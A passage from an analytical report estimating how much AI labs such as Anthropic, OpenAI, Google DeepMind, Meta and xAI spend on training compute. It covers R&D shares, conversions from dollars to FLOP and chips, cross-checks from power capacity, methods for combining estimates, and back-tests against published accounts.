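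OpenAI is probably the best match for Anthropic among the three. A lab at the frontier has to experiment to find out which ideas work, while a lab further behind can copy some of the answers and put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, as Anthropic has accused MiniMax of training on more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Z.ai is also behind the frontier, but its share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three data points too few to settle the matter.

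OpenAI's own share may have changed since 2024. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concludes that GPT-5 had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it learned how to scale up the later stages of training.

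### The largest run's share

OpenAI's 2024 figures also give an estimate of m. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware than about the FLOP, so it estimated the cost of using 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The geometric means of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which give a cost of about $390 million. That is roughly 80% of the $480 million for all of OpenAI's final runs.

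The other models were much cheaper. Training GPT-4o would have cost roughly $40 million at $2 per GPU-hour and 30% utilisation, based on the middle of Epoch AI's range, about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At MiniMax, the largest run's share was about 40%.

GPT-4.5's training run cost nearly 8% of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. A run that cost the same would have been just over 4% of the projected spending for 2025, and GPT-5's run was smaller. The combined share f × m can therefore halve in a year.

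There is more data on how training compute divides among models across the whole industry. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, needed this to forecast how many models will exceed the compute thresholds that governments use in regulation. They first projected the total compute for AI, which grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year in their median case. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. They then divided the training compute by model size with a simple rule:

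share of training compute used by models of size x or smaller = (x / M)ᵏ

M is the training compute of the year's largest model, and Kumar and Manning estimated k from data for 2017 to 2023. If k is 1, models trained with at least a tenth of M use 90% of the compute, and models in the next band, between a hundredth and a tenth of M, use 9%. Their estimates of k ranged from 0.9 to 1.1, so the top band's share only varies from 87% to 92%. To turn compute into a number of models, they filled each band with randomly chosen models until its compute was used up.

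They also needed the largest model's share of the total. In their data, GPT-3 took 46% of the compute in 2020, and Google's Minerva took 15% in 2022. They used a range from 5% to 50%. These are shares of all developers' compute combined, so they would be too low for a single lab. If ten labs had equal compute and each put all of it into one training run, each run would use 10% of the industry's compute but 100% of its own lab's.

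The method's 90% intervals contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because the rule was fitted to data that included those years. The database also covers only notable models and misses many small ones. Kumar and Manning suggest lowering k to correct for this, and with k at 0.5 the top band would get only 68%.

The rule suggests that a forecaster can ignore most of a lab's small models. If a lab spent $1 billion on final runs, including $400 million on the largest, then under the rule with k at 1, another $500 million would go to runs costing $40 million or more, and only $100 million to cheaper runs.

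The 40% share for released models should not be applied to a lab's compute bill. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 accounted for about 7% of its total compute spending. Even at twice the utilisation of everything else, they would have performed only about 13% of the operations. Kumar and Manning took the 40% from an earlier forecast and note that public estimates vary widely. Applying it to Anthropic's first half of 2026 would give $3.6 billion for final runs, about three times the highest estimate from Denain and Wu's shares.

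### An estimate for Anthropic

The simplest version of the calculation treats the whole $5.93 billion remainder for the first half of 2026 as R&D compute and applies the three measured values of f:

- OpenAI's 9.6% gives $0.57 billion for all final runs.
- Z.ai's 12.3% gives $0.73 billion.
- MiniMax's 22.6% gives $1.34 billion.

If Anthropic divided its R&D compute like one of these companies, it spent roughly $0.6–1.3 billion on final runs in six months. But the three shares describe other companies' spending between 2024 and September 2025, and two of those companies had only a small fraction of Anthropic's R&D compute.

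The next table extends the calculation to the largest run and gives a range for each share. The R&D share ranges from 50%, which assumes that internal use took about a quarter of the $5.93 billion, to 73%, which assumes that free access and internal use cost nothing. The value of m ranges from MiniMax's to OpenAI's. The middle column is the geometric mean of the two ends, which is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

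| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute bill | $8.95 billion | $8.95 billion | $8.95 billion |
| R&D share, r | 50% | 60% | 73% |
| Final runs' share of R&D, f | 9.6% | 14.7% | 22.6% |
| Largest run's share of final runs, m | 40% | 57% | 80% |
| Cost of the largest run | $0.17 billion | $0.45 billion | $1.2 billion |

The highest figure is about seven times the lowest, even though the compute bill is known. But the three shares are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. If their errors are independent and each range is equally likely to contain the true value, the combined logarithmic half-width is the square root of the sum of the squares of the individual ones. This gives a factor of 1.8 in either direction, or $0.25–0.81 billion. The uncertainty in f contributes the most, followed by m, and a more precise compute bill would hardly narrow the estimate.

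Both ranges could still miss the true value. If Anthropic's f × m was 4%, as it may have been at OpenAI in 2025, the largest run cost about $0.2 billion. The number of releases also affects the estimate of m. With Denain and Wu's one-quarter shift, spending in the first half of 2026 corresponds to models released from April to September. Anthropic released several in that period, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September. If these came from separate large runs, m was probably closer to 40% than to 80%. But if they were updates built on a shared base model, one run may have accounted for most of the cost.

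### Converting dollars into FLOP

At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion buys 500 million chip-hours, or 1.8 × 10¹² chip-seconds. An H100-class chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so at 30% utilisation it performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The total is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The next table shows how much training $1 billion buys, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP, as the two assumptions vary.

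| Utilisation | $1.50 an hour | $2.00 an hour | $3.00 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 35% | 8.3 | 6.2 | 4.2 |

The same billion dollars can therefore buy anywhere from 1.8 × 10²⁶ to 8.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The number format also affects the estimate, and Denain and Wu use a peak speed about 1.5 times as high for a model trained with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. Anthropic also trains on a mix of Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips in undisclosed proportions, so $2 per H100-hour stands in for the price of a similar amount of computing on other hardware.

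Applying this conversion to Anthropic's largest run makes the range much wider. Multiplying the low ends of the five ranges gives 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and multiplying the high ends gives 9.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 32 times as much. Treating the five errors as independent gives a middle estimate of 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a range from 0.8 × 10²⁶ to 3.9 × 10²⁶.

Treating the errors as independent overstates the uncertainty in one respect. Denain and Wu's shares for MiniMax and Z.ai depend on an assumed price and utilisation. If the assumed price was too low, those companies' final runs cost more than estimated and f should be higher. But at a higher price, each dollar Anthropic spends buys fewer operations. The two errors offset each other in the FLOP estimate, at least if Anthropic pays similar prices. A forecaster who simulates the whole chain should therefore use the same price draw to estimate f and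 to convert dollars into FLOP.

Although this range is wide, Anthropic's largest run exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP under every combination in the tables. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more compute than that. It is uncertain whether the run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, another threshold that Kumar and Manning study.

### Starting from the hardware

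A forecaster can also estimate the cost of a known run from the number of chips, the training time and the price of the equipment. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of this kind. It covers 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each of which was among the ten models with the most training compute when it came out.

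Their preferred method charges a run for the value that its hardware loses during training. They first estimated what each chip cost with its share of the servers and the network. They then reduced that cost for the time between the chip's release and the start of training, because newer chips make older ones less valuable. The rate, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, leaves about 72% of the value after one year. The cost of the run is then approximately:

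amortised cost = value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

For example, a chip that cost $40,000 with its share of the other equipment is worth about $29,000 after a year. It is then losing value at an annual rate of 0.14 × ln 10, or about 0.32, times its current value. That is about $9,300 a year, or $1.07 an hour over the 8,760 hours in a year. At that rate, a run of 100 million chip-hours costs $107 million before electricity, compared with $200 million if the lab rents the chips for $2 an hour.

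Cottier and colleagues found a similar gap in their data, where costs based on public cloud prices were about twice as high on average. The purchase price is higher still. They estimated that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy, but that the final training run's share of that, plus energy, was $40 million. For a lab that rents most of its computing, as Anthropic does, public cloud prices are closer to what it pays, although large customers usually negotiate discounts.

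The amortised cost of these frontier runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval from 2.0 to 2.9. Costs estimated from cloud prices grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5. Cottier and colleagues had to estimate the production cost of Google's own chips, and leaving those chips out raised the rate to about 3. The choice of method thus affects the estimated cost of a single run more than the trend.

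The trend has since roughly matched the cost of one new model, GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Growth of 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 gives about $210 million for that date. Doubling this to reflect rental prices gives $420 million, close to the $390 million calculated from GPT-4.5's cluster. In 2024 Dario Amodei expected much faster growth, with single runs costing close to $1 billion that year.

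Cottier and colleagues also estimated that developing a model, including experiments and failed attempts, takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, based mainly on models from 2020 to 2022. This would put f between 25% and 83%, above all three of Denain and Wu's estimates. The difference is partly one of definition, because a company's R&D compute also includes basic research and models that it never releases. Labs may also do more experiments for each final run than they used to. Either way, multiplying the cost of a known run by 4 would greatly underestimate a frontier lab's R&D compute.

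The closest newer growth rates are for whole compute bills. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. If Anthropic's bill keeps growing fourfold a year while the cost of its largest run grows 2.4-fold, that run's share of the bill will fall by 40% every year. A forecaster who holds r, f and m constant would then overestimate the run's cost by a factor of about 1.7 after one year and 2.8 after two.

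Extending the 2.4-fold trend to mid-2026 gives about $0.7 billion for the industry's most expensive run, or $1.4 billion at rental prices. The estimate for Anthropic should be compared with the rental-price figure, which is above even the highest value in the table, $1.2 billion. Both can be right if another lab made the most expensive run, or if Anthropic's largest run began before January and part of its cost fell in 2025. Single runs may also be growing more slowly than they did before 2024, as GPT-5's smaller run suggests.

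## Chip and power data as a check, and labs inside larger companies

Outsiders can sometimes measure the chips, buildings and electricity behind a lab's compute bill. This physical evidence can show whether the bill is plausible, but not how much of it went on a training run. Google, Meta and SpaceX don't publish compute bills for their AI labs, so estimates for those labs have to start from the chips.

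### From dollars to chips

The conversion needs a spending rate and a price:

H100-equivalents = yearly spending rate / (price per H100-equivalent hour × 8,760)

A lab that spends $10 billion a year on H100-equivalents at $2 an hour each has about 570,000 of them, since a year has 8,760 hours. Epoch AI made this calculation for OpenAI from reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It also made a separate estimate from the power capacity OpenAI had disclosed. The table compares the two, with 90% ranges in brackets. The spending rates in the first row come from the constant-growth formula used earlier for Anthropic.

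| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending rate, if growth was smooth | $10.2 billion a year | $24.4 billion a year |
| H100-equivalents from spending | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |
| H100-equivalents from power | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) |
| Hourly price at which that spending rate buys the power-based number | $3.03 | $1.60 |

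The power estimate depends on which chips OpenAI used. Counting its share of the server and other computing equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents. OpenAI added 1.3 gigawatts in 2025. Its total at the end of the year would have been about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all of that new power had gone to H100s, and nearly 2 million if it had all gone to GB200s. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's new chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, with a delay for installation.

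The two estimates for 2025 are 6% apart, but for 2024 the spending estimate is 32% higher. One reason is that annual totals are a better guide to the spending rate at the end of the second year than at the end of the first. The two straight-line paths described earlier put OpenAI's rate at the end of 2024 between $6.8 billion and $13.6 billion, a factor of two. For the end of 2025, the range is $19.0 billion to $25.8 billion.

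Price probably matters too. One-year rentals of an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. If OpenAI was still paying the older prices under existing contracts, its money bought fewer chips than it would have at market prices. The two estimates would match exactly at $3.03 an hour. They would also match at about $2 an hour if OpenAI's spending had stayed flat through 2024 and risen steeply afterwards, but its power capacity tripled during 2024, so flat spending is hard to believe. Rounding explains less of the gap, because the disclosed 0.6 gigawatts could be anything from 0.55 to 0.65, and even the top of that range would give only about 416,000 H100-equivalents.

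The 2024 gap is also smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, at about 0.8 standard deviations of the difference between them. The gap matters more for growth, because OpenAI's computing capacity grew 4.5-fold between the two dates according to the power estimates and 3.2-fold according to the spending estimates.

Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them for specific dates. But OpenAI didn't say whether its gigawatts cover only computing equipment (IT power) or the whole facility, including cooling. If they cover the whole facility, OpenAI may have had only a little over 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumed IT power partly because the result agreed better with the estimate from spending, so the close match between the two estimates for 2025 is not entirely independent evidence.

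### When one price no longer works

By 2026, the price of an hour of computing varied so much between contracts that relying on a single price could be badly misleading. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, from October 2026, for 110,000 chips that Epoch AI presumes to be Nvidia's Blackwell generation. That works out to about $11.50 per chip-hour, or $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour. In August 2025, surveys had put the price of Blackwell chips at $3.30 to $3.96 an hour.

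Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 shows how large the error can be. At $1.50 per H100-equivalent hour, the $9.9 billion bill would rent about 3 million H100-equivalents for the quarter. But about $5 billion of it paid for more expensive short-term capacity. If Anthropic paid the same rate for that capacity as Google is paying SpaceX, the whole bill rented only about 2 million. Anthropic has not published the price, so the 2 million figure is only an illustration. The Tribune reports that Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near term, which would make an average price from older contracts even less reliable.

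### The conflict over Anthropic's capacity

Anthropic's spending and power figures seem to disagree. Its reported cloud spending for 2025 was $6.8 billion, or 42% of OpenAI's, though the accounts it filed later would raise that share to 45%. But OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about 74% of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts.

Part of the gap comes from comparing a year's spending with capacity on its last day. Anthropic incurred about 40% of its 2025 compute expense in the last three months of the year. Judging by the quarters on either side of New Year, it was spending at an annual rate of about $12.6 billion on 31 December. That is 52% of OpenAI's rate, if OpenAI's spending grew smoothly.

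Cheaper chips could account for the rest. Anthropic would have to pay about 30% less per gigawatt than OpenAI to get 74% as much power for 52% as much spending. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips, while Anthropic relies heavily on Trainium and TPU chips, which Amazon and Google design themselves. Epoch AI cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, that a recent TPU costs 44% less per hour to own and run than an Nvidia GB200 of similar speed. This makes a 30% discount plausible, but the estimate is for a newer TPU than most of those Anthropic could have used in 2025, and suppliers don't have to pass on their savings.

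Differences in efficiency explain much less. Trainium2, the version Anthropic used in 2025, provides about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 980 for a mix of Nvidia chips and TPUs. If Anthropic's fleet was about half Trainium2, as Epoch AI estimates, it averaged about 865 per megawatt, 3% below OpenAI's average of roughly 890. A customer paying for computing rather than electricity would therefore expect to pay about 3% less per gigawatt for Anthropic's mix.

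How the memo counted power could matter more. It may have compared facility power at Anthropic with IT power at OpenAI. If cooling and other overheads added 30% to the IT power, Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts of facility power would equal about 1.1 gigawatts of IT power, or 57% of OpenAI's, close to the 52% from spending. The memo may also have counted capacity that was switched on but that Anthropic had not yet begun to pay for.

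The last possible explanation is that OpenAI was biased. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that the memo had the subject line "Compute is the ballgame" and described Anthropic as on "a meaningfully smaller curve". OpenAI therefore had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity and overstate its own. Either distortion would make the reported 74% too low, so correcting it would widen the conflict. Bias could help explain the conflict only if OpenAI had overstated Anthropic's starting point, for instance to make Anthropic's later growth look slow. An honest mistake could go in either direction, since OpenAI was estimating another company's capacity from outside.

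Amazon's data center sites suggest that Anthropic had well over 42% of OpenAI's computing capacity. Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates drew over 600 megawatts. If Anthropic had only 42% of OpenAI's capacity, or 0.8 gigawatts, it would have had less than 200 megawatts, under a quarter of the total, for everything else, including the computing it rented from Google. Yet suppliers other than Amazon accounted for about 40% of its compute expense in the first nine months of the year. A second Amazon campus, in Mississippi, has the equivalent of another 200,000 H100s and is probably also for Anthropic. Together the two sites would use more than 0.8 gigawatts.

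Each explanation needs different data to test it:

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Late growth | OpenAI's compute expense by quarter, to set beside Anthropic's |
| Cheaper chips | The number of chips of each type that Anthropic rents, and the price of each |
| Different efficiency | Measured power use at Trainium sites, since Amazon has not published full specifications |
| Accounting | Whether each gigawatt figure means IT or facility power, and whether it includes capacity not yet in use |
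| Error or bias in the memo | A capacity figure from Anthropic or its suppliers |

Anthropic's prospectus provides little of this. Tom's Hardware found that it names the types of chip but gives no percentages and no gigawatts.

Converting both figures to chip counts removes much of the conflict. At 2025 contract prices of $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent hour, spending at a rate of $12.6 billion a year would rent 0.9 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate, which starts from the memo's 1.4 gigawatts, is 1.19 million, with a 90% range of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Late growth and somewhat lower chip prices are enough to explain the remaining difference. Anthropic's accounts show the late growth, but the lower prices are still an inference.

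### Combining two estimates

A forecaster with two reasonable estimates of the same quantity can do better by averaging them than by choosing one. It makes sense to average their logarithms because the errors are mostly multiplicative. For example, a price that is 20% too low makes the chip count 25% too high. The more precise estimate should get more weight.

The first step is to turn each 90% range into a standard deviation, s. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 90% range is 3.29 standard deviations wide:

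s = ln(high / low) / 3.29

Precision is 1/s², and each estimate's weight is its share of the total precision. The combined estimate is:

ln(combined) = w₁ × ln(estimate 1) + w₂ × ln(estimate 2), where w₁ = (1/s₁²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²) and w₂ = 1 − w₁

For OpenAI at the end of 2025, s is 0.23 for the spending estimate and 0.17 for the power estimate, so their weights are 36% and 64%. The combined estimate is 1.70 million H100-equivalents. Its standard deviation is one divided by the square root of the total precision, or 0.136, which gives a 90% range of 1.36 to 2.13 million. For the end of 2024, the weights are 26% and 74%, and the combined estimate is about 412,000, with a 90% range of 323,000 to 526,000.

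If the errors in the power and spending estimates are independent, combining the two gives a standard deviation for 2025 that is 20% smaller than that of the power estimate alone. With a correlation of 0.5, even the best possible weighting would reduce it by only 4%, and at about 0.75 the spending estimate would add nothing. The errors are probably somewhat correlated, because OpenAI is the ultimate source of both sets of figures and the interpretation of the power disclosure was chosen partly because it agreed with the spending estimate.

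The gain is smallest when two estimates rest on the same leak. Suppose that several analysts start from one leaked spending figure with a typical error of 20%, and each adds an independent error of 10% when converting it into chips. The variance of their average is:

variance = L² + A² / n

L is the error in the leak, A is the error each analyst adds, and n is the number of analysts. One analyst's estimate has a typical error of about 22%. Averaging two estimates reduces it to 21%, and averaging a thousand only reduces it to 20%, because they all use the same faulty number. A forecaster who mistook two such estimates for independent ones would calculate a typical error of 16% for their average.

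It is easy to count the same source twice for Anthropic, because Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending and its estimate of the company's chips at the end of 2024 both rely on The Information's reports. The same can happen with the OpenAI memo for 2025. Anyone who averages the memo's 1.4 gigawatts with the 1.19 million H100-equivalents calculated from it counts the memo twice.

### From a parent company's chips to its lab

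Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI need a different calculation. It starts with the chips the parent company owns and subtracts those still in storage, being installed, or used by cloud customers, advertising systems and tenants. It then adds any computing the lab rents elsewhere. The table shows Epoch AI's medians for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets. Because the figures are medians of uncertain quantities, they don't multiply or add exactly.

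| | Google DeepMind | Meta Superintelligence Labs | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned by the parent | 4.98 | 2.31 | Estimated from operating sites |
| In operation | 3.42 | 1.72 | 0.55 |
| The lab's share | 46% (32–67%) | 52% (33–81%) | 100% |
| Rented or at other sites | None included | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Available to the lab | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) |

#### Google DeepMind

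Alphabet, Google's parent company, has said that about half of its computing for machine learning served Google Cloud in 2025. Some of that half counts as DeepMind's, because Google Cloud also runs Gemini, DeepMind's main model, for companies. Epoch AI estimated this share at 35%, reasoning that Google probably sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI did, and that Anthropic's computing for all its customers was under 1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI attributed 57% of the other half to DeepMind, which covers research and Gemini's use in Google's own products. DeepMind's share of Google's total computing for machine learning is then 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57%, or 46%.

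The 57% figure is mostly judgement. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of all Google's computing. None of that would come from the half used for cloud, so only a tenth of the total would be left for Gemini's consumer products, search, advertising, maps and everything else. Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's, which uses a great deal of AI computing, so either the 40% is too high or the two companies' figures measure different things.

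One useful line in Alphabet's accounts is "Alphabet-level activities", which is mainly shared AI research and development but also includes staff, charity and legal costs. It came to $16.76 billion in 2025, up 60% from $10.5 billion in 2024, and was nearly 90% of what OpenAI spent on R&D. If about $17 billion a year of it went to AI research by the end of 2025, and half of that paid for computing at $1 per H100-equivalent hour, DeepMind's research had nearly 1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks the true cost may be below $1, because Google makes its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud provider's profit margin. At a lower cost, the same money would buy more H100-equivalents, perhaps implausibly many, so computing may account for less than half of the spending.

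About two-thirds of the variance in the DeepMind estimate comes from the lab's share of Google's chips, and the rest from the number of working chips. Even a brief further disclosure from Alphabet about how it divides its chips would therefore improve the estimate much more than a better count of them.

Converting the chips back into dollars also depends on the hourly price used. At $1 an hour, 1.58 million H100-equivalents cost about $14 billion a year, but at OpenAI's implied price of $1.60 they would cost $22 billion. The lower figure is closer to what DeepMind costs Alphabet, while the higher one is fairer for comparing DeepMind's resources with those of a lab that rents its chips.

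#### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta has no large cloud business to subtract, but the large AI models it uses to choose which posts and advertisements people see run on the same kinds of chips as its language models. In mid-2025, podcast commentators guessed that these recommender systems took 50–60% of Meta's chips, and SemiAnalysis put the AI lab's share of the computing Meta added that year at about half. Epoch AI settled on a median of just over half and describes the reasoning as "vibe-sy".

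Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capex would go to its core business, but this doesn't establish how its AI spending was divided between recommender systems and generative AI, because capex also pays for things other than AI. If 70% of Meta's capex went to AI and the core business took 51% of the total, 30 percentage points of that 51% would be for things other than AI, leaving 21 for recommender systems. Recommender systems would then get only 30% of the AI spending, and generative AI would get 70%.

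The one firm piece of evidence for 2024 is a cluster of 100,000 H100s that Meta built late that year to train frontier models. It made up about 15% of the AI computing Meta owned and sets a rough minimum for the lab. Epoch AI's estimate for the lab is 248,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 124,000 to 480,000, all of which is above that minimum.

#### xAI

xAI has the narrowest range because almost all its chips were in two known places. At the end of 2025, the Colossus 1 data centre had 200,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation and 30,000 newer ones, or about 276,000 H100-equivalents. The first phase of Colossus 2 added 110,000 GB200s, worth about 278,000 more. The main uncertainties are whether part of the second phase was already running and how much computing xAI rented. (Epoch AI's announcement of these estimates gives a slightly lower total, 615,000.)

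SpaceX's prospectus helps bound the estimate of rented compute. It reports that infrastructure and cloud computing costs in the AI business rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025, but this includes the cost of buildings and networks. Epoch AI inferred a cloud bill of $1–2 billion a year, enough to rent 57,000 to 114,000 H100-equivalents at $2 an hour. Even a large error in this estimate would barely change the total.

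The calculation became harder in May 2026, when SpaceX began leasing out its sites. By mid-year, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 and 2. Anthropic had rented Colossus 1, which left around 1.1 million for xAI, or less if Anthropic was already using part of Colossus 2. Google's lease takes another 280,000 starting in October.

SpaceX's third-quarter results show how far its AI business has moved towards leasing. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports that the segment's revenue was $7.56 billion, up from $813 million a year earlier. Most of this came from renting out computing capacity, according to Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. Anthropic's original rent of $1.25 billion a month would alone make up about half of the segment's revenue for the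 quarter. The segment also includes the social network X, and Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, lists xAI's model Grok and Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX bought, among the other sources of growth.

These figures confirm that much of SpaceX's new equipment serves tenants, but they don't show how many chips are left for xAI. That can be roughly estimated from the rents. Anthropic is due to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. At the price Google is paying, that would rent about 940,000 H100-equivalents. Adding Google's lease and a small one to the start-up Reflection AI brings the total to nearly 1.3 million. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.8 million by early 2027, or about 2.1 million with Colossus 1 included. That would leave xAI with 0.8 million, less than it had in mid-2026. If SpaceX builds faster, xAI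 could instead have much more than it had then.

### Why group capex is a poor stand-in

Capex gives a fair idea of how much capacity a company is building. Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* puts the cost of a gigawatt at roughly $30–50 billion. SpaceX expects to spend $35–40 billion in the last quarter of 2026, enough for 0.7 to 1.3 gigawatts at that price. It had 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, according to Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue*, and expects about 3 by the end of the year. The planned increase of about 1.3 gigawatts is at the top of the range, which is plausible if SpaceX paid for some of the equipment earlier.

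The method fails when it infers the lab's budget from the group's capacity. SpaceX's capex nearly tripled in a year, to $19.6 billion in the third quarter, and $16.4 billion of that was for AI. But xAI's own computing could shrink or grow over the next few months, depending on how fast SpaceX builds and how much it leases. Google's capex has a similar problem because it includes chips to rent to Anthropic. A forecaster who treats growth in that capex as growth at DeepMind would count a competitor's computing as DeepMind's.

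Even without tenants, a change in the lab's share can outweigh the growth in capex. Suppose a parent company increases its spending on AI chips by 70% in a year. If the lab's share of the new chips rises from 25% to 50%, spending on chips for the lab grows 3.4-fold. If the share falls from 50% to 30%, that spending grows only 2%. Alphabet and Meta don't publish these shares, and Meta's probably rose in 2025 as it hired heavily for its new lab.

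Capex adds to a company's stock of chips each year. A company that spends $10 billion on chips in each of two years, at the same prices, has twice as many working chips after the second year as after the first, although its capex hasn't grown. Training runs can use the whole stock, including chips bought in earlier years. Where a parent company reports a line for research, such as Alphabet-level activities, growth in that line is closer than capex growth to the growth in training spending, even though the line includes salaries and legal costs.

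## Testing estimates against accounts published later

A back-test takes estimates based only on information available before a lab's accounts were published and compares them with the published figures. This differs from comparing spending with chips, which checks one estimate against another. Anthropic's filings made a back-test possible for a large frontier lab in the autumn of 2026.

### How to run a back-test

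1. **Freeze the data.** Choose a past date and keep only figures published by then, in the version then in print. For 1 January 2026, this means The Information's totals of $2.5 billion and $6.8 billion for Anthropic's compute in 2024 and 2025. The accounts with the correct 2025 figure appeared ten months later.
2. **Write down the forecast, its range and every choice behind it.** If the model uses revenue, the forecaster also has to forecast revenue.
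3. **Measure the error as ln(forecast / actual).** A forecast of twice the actual bill has an error of 0.69, and a forecast of half has −0.69. In percentages these would be +100% and −50%, which makes forecasts that are too high look worse.
4. **Count how often the stated ranges contained the answer.** Out of ten independent 90% ranges, about nine should. Three or more misses would still happen by luck about 7% of the time, so a handful of forecasts can expose only very bad ranges. Width matters too, since anyone can avoid misses by giving enormous ranges.
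5. **Repeat the test with constant growth.** That model needs only past compute bills. If a revenue model can't beat it, the revenue data have added nothing.

### Press reports against accounts

The inputs need testing before the models do. The table compares press figures with the accounts, in billions of dollars.

| Figure | Press | Accounts | Press error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic compute, 2025 | 6.8 | 7.33 | −7% |
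| Anthropic revenue, 2025 | 4.5 | 4.585 | −2% |
| Anthropic compute, 2024 | 2.5 | about 2.44 | about +2% |
| Anthropic revenue, 2024 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.386 | +4% to +55% |
| Anthropic revenue, Q2 2026 | 10.9 | 11.56 | −6% |
| Anthropic revenue, Q3 2026 | 16.8 | 16.96 | −1% |
| OpenAI revenue, 2025 | 13 | 13.07 | −1% |

Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that revenue rose by 1,089% in 2025, and the accounts' figure for 2024 revenue is calculated from that increase. The 2024 compute figure is the least certain because it is calculated from a rounded growth factor.

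Timing explains some of the differences. The $10.9 billion for the second quarter was a projection, which MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* (2026) quotes from the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic told investors it had earned the $16.8 billion for the third quarter, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's $80.7 Billion Loss Pre-IPO* (2026).

Epoch AI allowed for an error of about 20% in the press totals for compute, which gives ranges of $2.1–3.0 billion for 2024 and $5.67–8.16 billion for 2025. The figures in the accounts fall inside both ranges. However, the range of $400–600 million for 2024 revenue in Zitron's article was slightly too high. Epoch AI's assumption about cloud partners' fees implied $0.9–1.8 billion of sales through them in 2025, which was too low. Both of these ranges combined reported figures with an outsider's inference.

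An accurate figure can also mislead a forecaster if it measures something other than compute expense. Zitron quotes a report that Anthropic burned $5.6 billion of cash in 2024, more than half of it in a single payment for access to data centres. Adding revenue brings total cash spending to about $6 billion, roughly two and a half times that year's compute expense. A forecaster who used cash burn to estimate compute expense would have made a far larger error than any in the table.

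Leaks also included ratios of server costs to revenue. AIgazine's *Anthropic Projects Lower Infrastructure Costs Than OpenAI's*, a second-hand source, gives server costs of around 600% of revenue for 2024 and 140% for 2025, based on internal projections. The accounts imply about 630% and 160%, so the article was right about the steep fall. Multiplying its 2025 ratio by the filed revenue gives $6.4 billion, 12% below the actual server costs.

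#### The R&D split

The leaked figure for Anthropic's R&D compute in 2025, $4.1 billion or 60% of the total, is harder to test. That total was $0.53 billion too low, so the R&D share was between 56%, if none of the missing money went on R&D, and 63%, if all of it did.

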